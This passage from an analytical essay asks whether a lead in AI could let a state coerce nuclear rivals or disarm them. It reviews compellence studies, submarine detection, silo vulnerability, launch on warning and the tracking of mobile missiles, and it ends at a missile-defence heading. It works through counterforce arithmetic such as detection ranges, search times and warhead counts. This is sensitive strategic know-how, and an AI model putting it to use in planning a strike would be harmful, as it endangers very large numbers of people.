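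Conflicting results are not surprising when there are this many ways to choose cases and count winners. Bell and Macdonald (2019) offer another reason in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*. They think nuclear crises follow several different logics, so an average across all of them depends heavily on which ones a researcher includes.

### Ten nuclear threats

Downes and Glaser looked more narrowly for cases in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use a nuclear weapon if refused. They found only ten such threats since 1945, in nine cases, and two of the ten barely qualify. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat against Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969.

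That is a success rate of 30 per cent. The ten are not a random sample, and even if they were, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

Downes and Glaser argue that in most crises, both sides know about each other's arsenals from the start and have already taken them into account when they decide to stand firm. The arsenals therefore do little to predict who will win, and the outcome depends on what each side learns during the crisis about how much the other cares. But a target that enters a conflict without expecting a nuclear threat has not yet considered the nuclear balance, and a very unequal balance can make it concede once it does. They do not think having more weapons matters when both sides have large forces that can survive an attack.

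### Four cases

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, the closest any state has come to being able to use them without fear of a nuclear reply. Japan, the clearest case of a state surprised by the new weapon, surrendered within days of the two atomic bombings, but the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it, and historians still argue about which mattered more. The monopoly achieved much less against the Soviet Union, which tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States sent bombers to Britain, but an airlift of food and coal kept the city going until the blockade ended.

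Those years are still a poor test of what a monopoly can do. The American arsenal was small, and the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in response to an attack. Washington also never told Moscow to leave Eastern Europe or face nuclear attack, so nobody knows how Moscow would have responded.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union and much stronger conventional forces nearby. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from the island. In return, President Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept the case as a success for nuclear compellence, though not an overwhelming one, while Downes and Glaser think both sides achieved something. Ruiz and Preble say the most dangerous moment of the crisis convinced Kennedy that nuclear superiority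 was of no use.

In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews from an online forum for diplomatic historians, Beardsley used the Cuban missile crisis to question how researchers decide which state is the "challenger". The United States was the challenger if the crisis began with its demand that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. If the crisis began when the Soviet Union shipped them, the United States was defending the status quo, which is supposed to be easier than challenging it.

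The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 was a border conflict, mainly over two islands in the Ussuri River. China had tested its first nuclear device only five years earlier and had little ability to retaliate against Soviet cities. After Soviet nuclear threats, it agreed to negotiate. Kroenig codes the outcome as a Soviet victory, the ICB project codes it as a stalemate, and Sechser and Fuhrmann call it a "feeble" success. The judgement depends largely on what one thinks the Soviet Union was demanding. It succeeded if it wanted talks, but failed if it wanted Zhenbao, the island at the centre of the fighting, because the September settlement let Chinese troops stay there. Even with an enormous nuclear advantage, the Soviet Union won only a minor concession from China.

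North Korea acquired nuclear weapons too late to appear in these datasets. Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over the North at roughly 1,000-fold, and the American nuclear stockpile is about 60 times as large as the North's. Washington has demanded for three decades that North Korea give up its nuclear programme, but in that time the country has gone from perhaps one or two bombs' worth of plutonium to about 60 warheads.

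Nuclear weapons cannot explain all of this. When American officials considered bombing a North Korean reactor in 1994, one of their main worries was the North's artillery within range of Seoul. North Korea froze the reactor that year, but in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The case fits Winter-Levy's description, in the 80,000 Hours interview, of deterrence as an upper limit on coercion.

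### From warheads to an AI lead

Few of the superior states in these studies could expect to escape retaliation. The United States might have hoped to in Korea in 1950, and the Soviet Union in 1969, but by the 1970s each superpower could destroy the other regardless of which had more warheads. In the model, superiority barely changed E in those later crises, whereas the leader in the island example needed to cut it by 88 per cent. A finding that superiority did not help such states is therefore weak evidence about a leader that could escape retaliation. Kroenig's result, if it held up, would not show that such a leader would win either, because the extra victories might have come from conventional strength or from caring more about the outcome.

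If AI could make retaliation almost impossible, the target would begin to resemble the non-nuclear states that lost crises more often in Beardsley and Asal's data. The comparison holds only if both governments believe the target's arsenal is useless. Even a dozen warheads that might get through would make it invalid, however good the leading state's sensors are.

An AI lead could also produce the kind of surprise that Downes and Glaser describe. Suppose a target enters a crisis confident that its submarines are hidden, and halfway through, the state with the lead shows that it can find them. The target would have to recalculate under pressure and might concede quickly. But the only clear precedent is Japan, which had no nuclear weapons, and a target that has them could instead fire them early.

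A leader in AI might instead become far richer and stronger in conventional forces without gaining a nuclear advantage. There are almost no past examples of this, because the two kinds of superiority have nearly always gone together. Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasoning suggests that such a leader would do best where it could take what it wanted without nuclear weapons, as long as the target did not care enough to risk nuclear war.

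For an explicit nuclear threat, a success rate of three in ten is a better starting point than either of two slogans drawn from this literature. "Superior states win ten times as often" turns a comparison from a few dozen observations into a forecast about any demand. "Nuclear blackmail doesn't work" leaves out the demands that targets granted before anyone called them a crisis. The estimate should be much lower than three in ten if the leader is demanding disarmament, and higher if the leader only wants talks.

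## Whether submarines at sea could be found

A government planning a disarming strike would know where to find its rival's silos, bomber bases and submarine ports, but not the missile submarines at sea. These nuclear-powered boats carry long-range ballistic missiles, stay submerged for months and move slowly to keep quiet. The main threat to them is the attack submarine, which hunts ships and other submarines.

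In peacetime most countries keep only some of their submarines at sea, so there are not many to find. The Hoover Institution's *Submarines* gives the American total as 14. The other figures below are rough public estimates, since navies keep their patrol schedules secret.

| Country | Missile submarines | Usually at sea in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 8 to 10 |
| Russia | About 12 | A few, with no reliable public count |
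| China | 6 | Probably at least 1 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | At least 1 |
| France | 4 | At least 1 |

Missing even one boat could be disastrous for the attacker. China, for example, has an average of 12 submarine warheads per boat. A government that sees a crisis coming can also send more boats to sea. This is one reason Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind.

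### Sound, light and radar in seawater

Seawater absorbs radio waves so strongly that even the very low frequency signals navies use to communicate with submarines penetrate only tens of metres. Radar uses much shorter waves, which barely get below the surface. A radar satellite can therefore detect a deep submarine only through its effects on the surface.

Light does only slightly better. Fairly clear ocean water could plausibly halve the strength of a laser beam every 15 metres. A pulse that travels to a submarine at a depth of 90 metres and back would cross 180 metres of water and be halved 12 times, leaving about one part in 4,000. At twice the depth, about one part in 17 million would be left.

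Low-frequency sound can travel far underwater, so navies mostly hunt submarines with sonar. Passive sonar only listens, so it doesn't give away the listener, but it shows only the direction of a sound and at best a rough distance. Active sonar sends out pulses and picks up the echoes. A submarine can usually hear the pulses from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, so its crew has time to avoid detection.

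Tom Stefanick of the Brookings Institution has worked on undersea warfare since 1985. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites Chinese naval estimates of how far away American sonar could detect a Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre gap between Japanese islands. For a slow submarine, the range was 1 to 6 kilometres with an array towed by a ship and 5 to 63 kilometres with a large array on the seabed. A fast submarine makes more noise, which raised the upper limit to 49 kilometres for the towed array and 90 kilometres for the seabed array.

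Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, shipping has recently been raising the noise about tenfold per decade. Submarines have also become quieter. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had detected the other boat.

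A more sensitive detector misses fewer submarines but mistakes more noise for them. Searching a large area means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a signal is a submarine. A network that made a million of these decisions an hour, and wrongly reported a submarine once in every 100,000, would raise 240 false alarms a day in a sea that might contain five submarines.

### How quickly a sighting goes stale

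Suppose a sensor finds a submarine and then loses it. At 5 knots, the boat could be anywhere within 120 nautical miles a day later, a circle of about 45,000 square nautical miles. With speed v and time t since the sighting, the area is

A = π(vt)².

After ten days the circle is a hundred times as large, or about 4.5 million square nautical miles. This is the outer limit, since a boat that zigzags will usually be closer to where it started.

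Geography can help the searcher, because Russia and China keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, in waters they can defend with ships, aircraft, mines and sensors. Strategists call these areas bastions, and Stefanick estimates that each country's cover about 3 million square kilometres in total. A submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in a circle that large little more than four days after being sighted, so the sighting would then be almost worthless.

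He then works out how long ten American attack submarines would need to find five missile submarines in such an area. Two hunt for each boat, in a patrol zone whose boundaries they already know. They detect everything within 10 kilometres, raise no false alarms and search at 10 kilometres per hour, and nobody interferes with them. If the missile submarines stayed still, the search would take 63 days. If they move, they can wander into water that the searchers have already covered, and the chance of having found a given boat after t days is roughly

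P = 1 − e^(−t/63).

A search takes about 180 days to reach a 95 per cent chance of finding any given submarine, and even then the chance of having found all five is only 77 per cent. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent.

The searchers would have to cover the sea about 40 times as fast to have a 95 per cent chance of finding all five within a week. That would take 400 attack submarines, or sonar that reached 400 kilometres instead of 10. In 2022 the United States had 50 attack submarines to cover the whole world. A rival looking for American missile submarines would have to search an area roughly ten times as large.

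A navy that wants to threaten missile submarines would therefore do better to follow them from port, starting in peacetime. But this ties up much of its fleet, and the defender knows where the followers have to wait.

### What AI could add

The most promising use of AI for finding submarines is analysing sonar data. A program can combine faint sounds from many sensors that would mean little separately, and Breaking Defense (2024) reported that algorithms were already doing this with scores of scattered sensors. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) found that, of the main technologies that might expose missile submarines, only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only incrementally.

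Software cannot recover a signal that noise has completely drowned out. According to Stefanick, neural networks in published tests still do worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise. Tracking programs can also fail above a certain density of false alarms, even with unlimited computing power. A defender can add false alarms cheaply by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia is developing a more elaborate decoy, Surrogat, an uncrewed vehicle that imitates a submarine and has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres.

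Another way to find a submarine is to look for its wake, which can slightly change the surface of the sea above. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes into a detailed image as a satellite moves, can sometimes pick up the pattern, even at night and through cloud. But the chance of detection drops sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, or if the wind is strong. Both superpowers put a lot of effort into this method during the Cold War, and Stefanick finds no evidence that it works reliably against missile submarines on patrol. The simplest countermeasure is to stay slow and deep, as these submarines already do. A defender could also feed the radar false echoes, though this requires knowing the satellite's position very accurately.

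Lasers on satellites face the losses described above and would also need a lot of power to search a wide area. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would have to fire about 2,000 one-joule pulses a second to hit a submarine three times in one pass. That takes 2 kilowatts and covers a strip only about 10 metres wide. By the same arithmetic, a strip 10 kilometres wide would take 2 megawatts. Clouds block the beam, and average cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait is between 50 and nearly 80 per cent. A fairly weak light pointed upwards from the sea surface could also blind the sensor or create false targets.

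Magnetic sensors detect the way a submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Current sensors can pick up this distortion at about 1 kilometre. Some people claim a range of 6 kilometres for quantum sensors, which use the behaviour of atoms to measure tiny fields. The distortion falls with the cube of distance, so the signal at 6 kilometres would be 216 times weaker than at 1 kilometre. *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that such sensors could make it possible to track and target submarines. In a talk at MIT, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez concluded that they do not address the problems that currently limit detection. Greater sensitivity also makes a sensor easier to fool with a magnetic decoy.

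Uncrewed underwater vehicles could in theory trail each boat, but they soon run out of energy. Chinese researchers calculated that a large vehicle with an improved power source could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 5 knots, enough to follow a slow submarine for about 12 days. Patrols can last months. If the submarine doubled its speed, the vehicle would last only about 30 hours.

Vehicles tracking a submarine in relay would need to call for replacements without revealing themselves. Stefanick generously assumes that they could signal covertly over 10 kilometres. Covering 10 million square kilometres of American patrol area would then take about 100,000 vehicles, with many more in transit or under repair. A bastion of 3 million square kilometres would take 30,000, but the defender could hunt them with its own ships and aircraft. A missile submarine can also lead its pursuer past friendly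 sensors, so that other forces can find the pursuer and chase it away.

### Improvements a rival would not notice

A state that runs better software on its existing sonar data gives its rival no sign that anything has changed, so the rival might keep using the same routes and noisy pumps for years. But the software can only find submarines that come within range of the sensors the state already has.

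New sensor networks could cover more of the sea, but most of them would be conspicuous. Radar and laser satellites emit signals that the other side can detect, and tens of thousands of underwater vehicles would need factories, ports and support ships. Passive arrays on the seabed are harder to notice because they emit nothing. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a planned five-layer Chinese network and a joint exercise in August 2025 in which Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time. Horowitz (2026) cautioned in testimony on China's undersea forces that public information about the country's uncrewed underwater vehicles and its Transparent Oceans initiative is limited.

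The defender can use the same technology to find the hunters, and near its own coast it has better data and shorter supply lines. Suppose an attack submarine takes an average of 60 days to find a missile submarine, and the defender's sensors take an average of 20 to find the attack submarine. If both searches are random, the defender has a 75 per cent chance of succeeding first. Better AI on both sides could leave these odds unchanged. A large AI lead could shift them, because only one side's search would speed up.

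### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

The Cold War offers the best evidence that a sea-based deterrent can be weaker than its owner thinks. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued that scholars had underestimated how well American intelligence could track Soviet submarines and mobile missiles. Cote (2019) likewise writes that the oceans hid American missile submarines but not Soviet ones.

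The US Navy developed underwater listening arrays in the 1950s that could pick out narrow bands of low-frequency sound from far away. Arrays along the East Coast could continuously track the George Washington, the first American missile submarine. Soviet submarines were noisier, and many had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. American attack submarines could then follow them. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, later said that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

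The CIA concluded in the 1970s that the Soviet Navy knew of American proposals to trail its missile submarines. But the Soviet Union seems to have learned how well the tracking worked partly from John Walker, a member of the US Navy who sold it secrets from the late 1960s until 1985. It built quieter submarines and kept more of them in bastions.

American attack submarines were so much quieter than Soviet missile submarines that they could follow them, but nobody ever tested whether the United States could have sunk all the Soviet submarines before any of them fired. Stefanick thinks it very unlikely that the United States will regain such an advantage in quietness over Russia or China.

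China's submarines are probably still the easiest of the three countries' to find, although the evidence is thin. In 2009 American naval intelligence rated China's current class more detectable than Russia's Akula attack submarines, but a retired US intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy could not be certain of finding them once a crisis had begun. Sanchez's reassuring conclusion may not apply to China, because the Belfer Center's summary limits it to submarine forces that are "currently survivable".

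### Forecasts that assume different races

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. Pimpale thinks AI could make dense networks of surveillance satellites affordable by automating most of the satellites' design and production. He estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead could be ready for a disarming strike in two to five years.

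Much of this disagreement is about the size of the lead. Stefanick assumes that detection technology will improve in parallel on both sides, and he compares their underwater vehicles at roughly similar levels of spending. A large AI lead could make both assumptions false. If AI-run factories could build his 100,000 trailing vehicles for $1 million each (a price invented for illustration), the fleet would cost $100 billion, roughly a tenth of annual US defence spending.

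But lower prices do not strengthen a submarine's signal. Averaging N independent observations reduces random noise by a factor of √N at best, so a hundred times as many satellites would reduce it at most tenfold. Averaging would not remove decoys or natural patterns that look like wakes. Pimpale's case is therefore more convincing for coverage than for detection.

*Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a study from the Australian National University, judged that the oceans would probably become transparent in most circumstances by the 2050s. Stefanick's 20-year period ends in 2045, which reduces the conflict between the two judgments. The Guardian's *Billion-dollar coffins?* (2025) reported that most claims of detection breakthroughs come from China and are largely speculative.

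A sensor that detects a submarine does not necessarily let its owner track every submarine continuously, though people often assume it does. A leader in AI would need to locate all of an opponent's submarines at the moment it struck everything else. National Security Journal's *Is the Stealth Submarine Era Over?* repeats a claim by Chinese researchers that new networks could reduce a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent. Even if that held in a real ocean, there would be a 23 per cent chance that at least one of five boats escaped, assuming each boat's chance was independent.

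It therefore matters how often a system can find the same submarine again. If it finds the submarine every hour, a boat moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within an area of about 79 square nautical miles by the next detection. If it finds the submarine once a day, that area is 576 times as large.

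## Whether missiles on land could be destroyed before launch

An attacker trying to destroy a weapon on land before launch has to know where it is, get a warhead there in time and hit it hard enough. Silos are easy to find because they don't move. Missile trucks are easy to destroy but can drive away, and bombers can take off.

### Accuracy and silos

A silo's concrete protects its missile from everything except a very close nuclear explosion. For most of the Cold War, few missiles were accurate enough to get that close. Engineers describe accuracy by C, the radius of the circle around the target in which half the warheads would land. If a warhead can destroy a silo from a distance R, the chance that it does so is roughly

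P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²).

When R equals C, the chance is 50 per cent. Halving C raises it to 94 per cent. Achieving the same increase with a bigger bomb would take about eight times the yield, because R grows with the cube root of the yield.

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known case that silos no longer offer much protection. They argue that the computer revolution has made both hardening and concealment less effective. They estimate that one warhead from an American land-based missile had a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and a 74 per cent chance in 2017. For warheads from submarine-launched missiles, the chance rose from 9 to 80 per cent. The last column of the table below applies these estimates to a hypothetical attack that aims two warheads at each of 300 silos.

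| American missile | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos left out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine, 1985 | 9% | 248 |
| Land-based, 1985 | 54% | 63 |
| Land-based, 2017 | 74% | 20 |
| Submarine, 2017 | 80% | 12 |

Even the best of these attacks has only about a five in a million chance of destroying every silo. A third warhead for each silo would cut the expected number of surviving silos to two or three, but the attack would need 900 warheads. Lieber and Press point out that the attacker could improve on this by watching which missiles fail after launch and sending spares. The attacker could also do worse, because the calculation treats failures as independent, and one faulty component could affect hundreds of warheads.

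An attack on US silos would have to be even larger. The United States has 450 silos, so two warheads for each would take 900, more than China's whole stockpile of 620. Air University's *Mobile Nuclear Posture, CONUS Deployment Constraints, and Movement Security* summarises a 2021 paper by a US Air Force fellow, which concluded that the silos are highly survivable against anything short of a massive, precisely coordinated nuclear attack.

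### The simulated attack on Russia

In an earlier article, *The End of MAD?* (2006), Lieber and Press simulated a surprise American attack on all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces in peacetime. The attack had a good chance of destroying every silo, bomber base, submarine and mobile missile, even when they assumed that American warheads were 20 per cent less accurate, that 30 per cent of the missiles failed, or that Russian silos were 50 per cent harder.

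The result depends on surprise. Lieber and Press assumed that most Russian submarines would be in port and most missile trucks in their garrisons. They also thought gaps in Russia's radar coverage could keep its leaders from noticing missiles fired from the Pacific until the warheads exploded. Russia has since built a new ring of early-warning radars.

Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, and Chen Yali replied in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (2006) that no American leader could be confident enough in such an attack to order it. Even Pimpale, who thinks AI could make a disarming strike feasible, says that the article they were answering makes several optimistic assumptions. A more basic problem, which Matthew Bunn and Kosta Tsipis raised in 1983, is that nobody has ever fired hundreds of missiles at once along the routes they would fly in a war. Test flights cannot rule out a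 small systematic error that would make all of them miss.

An AI lead would probably make less difference to attacking silos than to any other part of the problem, because the attacker already knows where the silos are and American warheads are accurate enough to destroy most of them. AI could help build more missiles and guide them better, but the harder task is hitting the silos before the missiles launch.

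### Launch on warning

A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Satellites can detect the heat of its exhaust soon after launch. If the target's leaders order a launch quickly enough, the attacker's warheads will hit empty silos. This practice, called launch on warning, protects missiles that could not survive a direct hit.

Pimpale estimates that a country's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. A missile from another continent would take longer than that to arrive, but he points out that missiles from submarines near the coast, or weapons already in orbit, could reach inland targets in less than 10 minutes. An attacker with a lead in AI might also use cyberattacks to delay the warning.

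A fast attack would be hard to carry out. Missiles that fly low to save time tend to be less accurate, and destroying a silo requires accuracy. The leader would need to bring many submarines close to the target's coast without raising suspicion, then time their missiles so that the first explosions did not give the remaining crews a reason to fire.

Launch on warning risks starting a war by mistake. In 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a large Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after detecting sunlight reflected from clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

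A crisis makes such mistakes more dangerous. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack but produces one convincing false alarm every ten years. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm has a 0.4 per cent chance of being real. During a crisis, when the chance of an attack that day is one in a thousand, this rises to 78 per cent. Leaders who rightly ignored the first alarm might reasonably act on the second, even if the same computer fault caused both.

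AI could help the target interpret its warning data, but specialists at the Federation of American Scientists meeting worried that using AI to combine data from early-warning sites could also make an error more likely. One of them argued that slow decisions can be useful because they leave time for diplomats to calm a crisis.

China may not yet be able to rely on launch on warning. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards it, but a missile can be fired on warning only if it already has its warhead, and China seems to keep nearly all of its warheads in storage. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that China's emphasis on silos leaves its forces much more vulnerable to a disarming strike in the near term than one would expect from its number of warheads.

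### Bombers

Bombers on the ground are the easiest targets. Their airfields are well known, the aircraft are far less protected than missiles in silos, and a single warhead can destroy a whole base. Even small conventional weapons can do a lot of damage. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia by lorry and attacked several airfields. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed 10 of them.

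In a crisis, crews can spread their bombers among other airfields or keep them ready to take off. Governments can take these steps earlier than they could launch missiles, because they can recall a bomber. Once the aircraft leave, an attacker needs current information to find them. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) examines the weather at two American bomber bases and two submarine bases in 2021. Satellites with ordinary cameras could have seen all four at once for only 64 of that year's 8,760 hours.

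Bombers add little to China's ability to retaliate, because it has so few warheads for them. They are more useful to the United States and Russia, but only if the crews have enough warning.

### Trucks that can drive away

In peacetime, Russia and China keep most of their missile trucks in garrisons whose locations are publicly known. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), for example, lists the locations of China's land-based missile brigades. In a crisis, the trucks leave their bases and move between hiding places. China's road-mobile DF-41 missile may carry several warheads, so failing to destroy even one truck could matter a great deal.

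A truck travelling at 60 kilometres per hour can be 20 kilometres away after a 20-minute gap between satellite passes. If the attacker launches a missile at the end of the gap, the truck can keep moving while the missile flies. The next table assumes that one warhead can destroy a truck within 5 kilometres, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Time since the last sighting | Farthest distance | Area to cover | Warheads needed, at least |
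|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute gap, instant strike | 20 km | 1,257 km² | 16 |
| 20-minute gap, 10-minute flight | 30 km | 2,827 km² | 36 |
| 20-minute gap, 30-minute flight | 50 km | 7,854 km² | 100 |

These are upper limits, because roads do not lead everywhere and trucks do not always drive at full speed. But a truck that moved twice as fast could hide in four times the area. More frequent satellite passes would help only up to a point. Even if a satellite saw the truck just as the attacker launched, the attacker would need 36 warheads to cover everywhere the truck could go during a 30-minute flight, unless it could redirect its weapons on the way.

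AI could reduce these numbers considerably. Sam Winter-Levy said in the 80,000 Hours interview that it might shrink the area an attacker has to search and bomb by orders of magnitude. Software could rule out roads that are too steep and bridges that are too weak, and learn which hiding places crews prefer. If it ruled out nine-tenths of the circle in the last row, the attacker would need 10 warheads per truck instead of 100. Attacking 100 trucks would then take 1,000 warheads rather than 10,000, which is more than all the world's military stockpiles combined.

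### Watching the roads from orbit

Cameras on satellites cannot follow trucks continuously, because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these conditions hold over land about 30 per cent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud, but no single radar method can follow a truck that stops and starts. Synthetic aperture radar gives detailed images of stationary objects. Another method detects moving trucks because their motion changes the frequency of the echo, but it loses them when they stop. A tracker therefore has to switch methods whenever a truck stops or starts, without confusing it with another vehicle.

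*Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, tests whether radar satellites could track missile trucks well enough for an attacker to destroy them before launch. MacDonald designed several satellite constellations and simulated how often they would detect the trucks. He then calculated how uncertain the attacker would be about each truck's position, and how many warheads it would need to cover the possible area. He modeled attacks on a peer with large nuclear forces and on a weaker opponent. Tracking required at least 50 satellites, depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. Cheap countermeasures, some already available, could defeat the system.

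Cost is probably the weaker of these two obstacles. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office priced a system of 21 large radar satellites at $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. Even under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched fairly fast vehicles only 40 to 67 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran note that the Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each can scan only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the large satellites, so matching the 21 would take about 2,100, at a cost of $10.5 billion to $21 billion. This estimate excludes launch costs and the difficulty of detecting slow trucks with a weaker radar, but AI-run factories could lower the price further.

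Searching a large territory still requires a large number of images. Air University's *The Periodicity Predicament* describes contracts that give American intelligence about 75,000 commercial images a week, or 7.4 a minute. It considers this far too few for targeting across Russia and China in a war. A much larger satellite fleet could fill many of the gaps in coverage, and examining the images would then require AI.

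### How the trucks can hide

The defender can make tracking harder in several ways, which Nikita Lalwani and Winter-Levy discuss in the 80,000 Hours interview:

- **Netting** over roads hides where a truck goes. Ordinary cloth does little against radar, but metal mesh can block it.
- **Tunnels and bridges** break the track, so the seeker has to watch every exit.
- **Decoys** force the seeker to follow and perhaps attack vehicles that carry no missile.
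- **Faster driving** enlarges the area a truck could reach between sightings.
- **Attacks on satellites** open gaps in coverage through which trucks can move. This would be very provocative in peacetime, but less so in a war.

*Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) argues that other researchers underestimate how hard mobile missiles are to track because they implicitly assume that crews will operate their missile trucks badly. MacDonald thinks that simple changes in operations would keep the trucks survivable today, and that technical countermeasures could do so into the near future. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar system could persistently track China's DF-31 missile, but thought that the American arsenal was large enough to threaten it anyway.

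A country can also disguise its real launchers as ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile that would fit inside a vehicle that looked identical to a common articulated lorry from the outside. According to Fetter and Sankaran, no one could have told these vehicles apart from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads, even with the best satellite images.

AI is most likely to help find a launcher when the launcher looks like something in its training data and the sensor has a clear view. It can sort millions of images far faster than human analysts and detect when a garrison is preparing to move. It cannot reconstruct what happened between two satellite passes or inside a tunnel. The defender may also save some countermeasures for a war, so no earlier image would show them.

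When launchers are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct identifications. Suppose there are 100 launchers among a million heavy trucks, and a program recognises 99 per cent of the launchers while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the other trucks. It would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 other trucks. Repeated observations could remove many of these errors, but the attacker would have to finish before the launchers moved again.

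### Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2025

During the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircrews spent weeks hunting for the trucks that fired Iraq's Scud missiles. They reported destroying about 80, but a later US Air Force study could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Many of the targets were decoys or other vehicles.

Israel did much better against Iran in 2025. According to CSIS, Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles and the next only tens, as Israel destroyed launchers and storage sites. This was partly because militaries have become much better at finding launchers, but also because Israel controlled much of Iran's airspace and could keep drones over likely launch areas. A country with strong air defences would be much harder to search.

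The campaign also took days, and Iran still fired more than 500 missiles in total. That can be a success against conventional missiles, because each one does limited damage, but an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state would need to destroy nearly all the launchers before any of them fired. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, reports that the United States, China and Russia are all sharply increasing their investment in this kind of hunt.

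### Deception against a better AI

Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may make war less transparent. The techniques that help one side recognise targets can also help the other create convincing decoys. For example, Fetter and Sankaran write that generative AI could imitate a missile unit's radio traffic, and that the defender could cheaply deploy hundreds of false transmitters for every real one.

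Geist also thinks some tracking problems may remain intractable, meaning the computing power they require grows too fast for any machine to supply. If a satellite sees ten similar trucks on one pass and ten on the next, there are about 3.6 million ways to match them. A computer can find the best match between two passes efficiently, but no known method is guaranteed to do so quickly across many passes. If every ambiguous meeting between trucks doubles the number of possible histories, a tracker with a million times more computing power can consider only about 20 more meetings.

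That limit protects launchers less than it seems to, because trackers can often get good results without considering every possibility. The attacker also may not need to tell real launchers from decoys. If one real launcher and nine decoys leave a tunnel, an attacker that can see all ten and has enough weapons can attack them all.

A large AI lead would also weaken the first part of Geist's argument. If the target's AI creates the false radio traffic, a much better system might find patterns the target did not know about. It might detect, for example, that fuel deliveries and guards go only to the real launchers. Pimpale expects the side with better AI to develop answers to countermeasures faster than the other side can invent them.

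But a weaker state does not need advanced AI to put metal mesh over a road or hide a missile in an ordinary lorry, and the leader in AI could not be certain that it had detected every such trick. Geist's case is therefore strongest where the target relies on physical concealment and random movement, and much weaker where the target relies on its own AI to fool the leader's better AI.

### Peacetime attacks and crisis threats

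The number of land-based missiles that would survive an attack depends partly on how many are out of garrison at the time. The most common error in estimating it is to use peacetime deployments to predict what would survive in a crisis, or the reverse. Suppose a state has 100 missile trucks, of which 5 are out of garrison in peacetime and 80 in a crisis. If an attacker destroys every truck in garrison and 90 per cent of those outside, an average of 0.5 trucks would survive an attack in peacetime and 8 would survive one in a crisis.

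Pimpale's peacetime attack is much less relevant to a leader that wants to coerce than to one that wants to strike without warning. A leader that makes a serious demand alerts the target to a crisis and gives it a reason to send out its trucks before the deadline. The leader could threaten to attack if it sees them leave, and better surveillance would make that threat more practical. But the target might then fire the missiles in its silos at the first sign of an attack, including a false one.

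Some of China's missile trucks might not yet be hidden when an attack comes. China would first have to take most of its warheads out of storage and fit them to missiles, and the leader in AI might notice. Fetter and Sankaran warn that the ability to detect such preparations could tempt a state that already believed war was imminent to strike before the weapons disperse.

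## Whether missile defence could stop the survivors

A leader whose first strike missed some submarines or missile trucks could still try to shoot down the missiles they fired. The United States has worked on missile defence for more than 65 years and spent about $400 billion on it. The American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) concluded that nobody had shown any of these systems to be effective against a realistic attack with long-range missiles. Pimpale agrees that current defences are grossly inadequate, but thinks AI could make good ones affordable. His case for a disarming strike depends on such defences, because he expects even a well-executed strike to miss something.

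### Three chances to hit a missile

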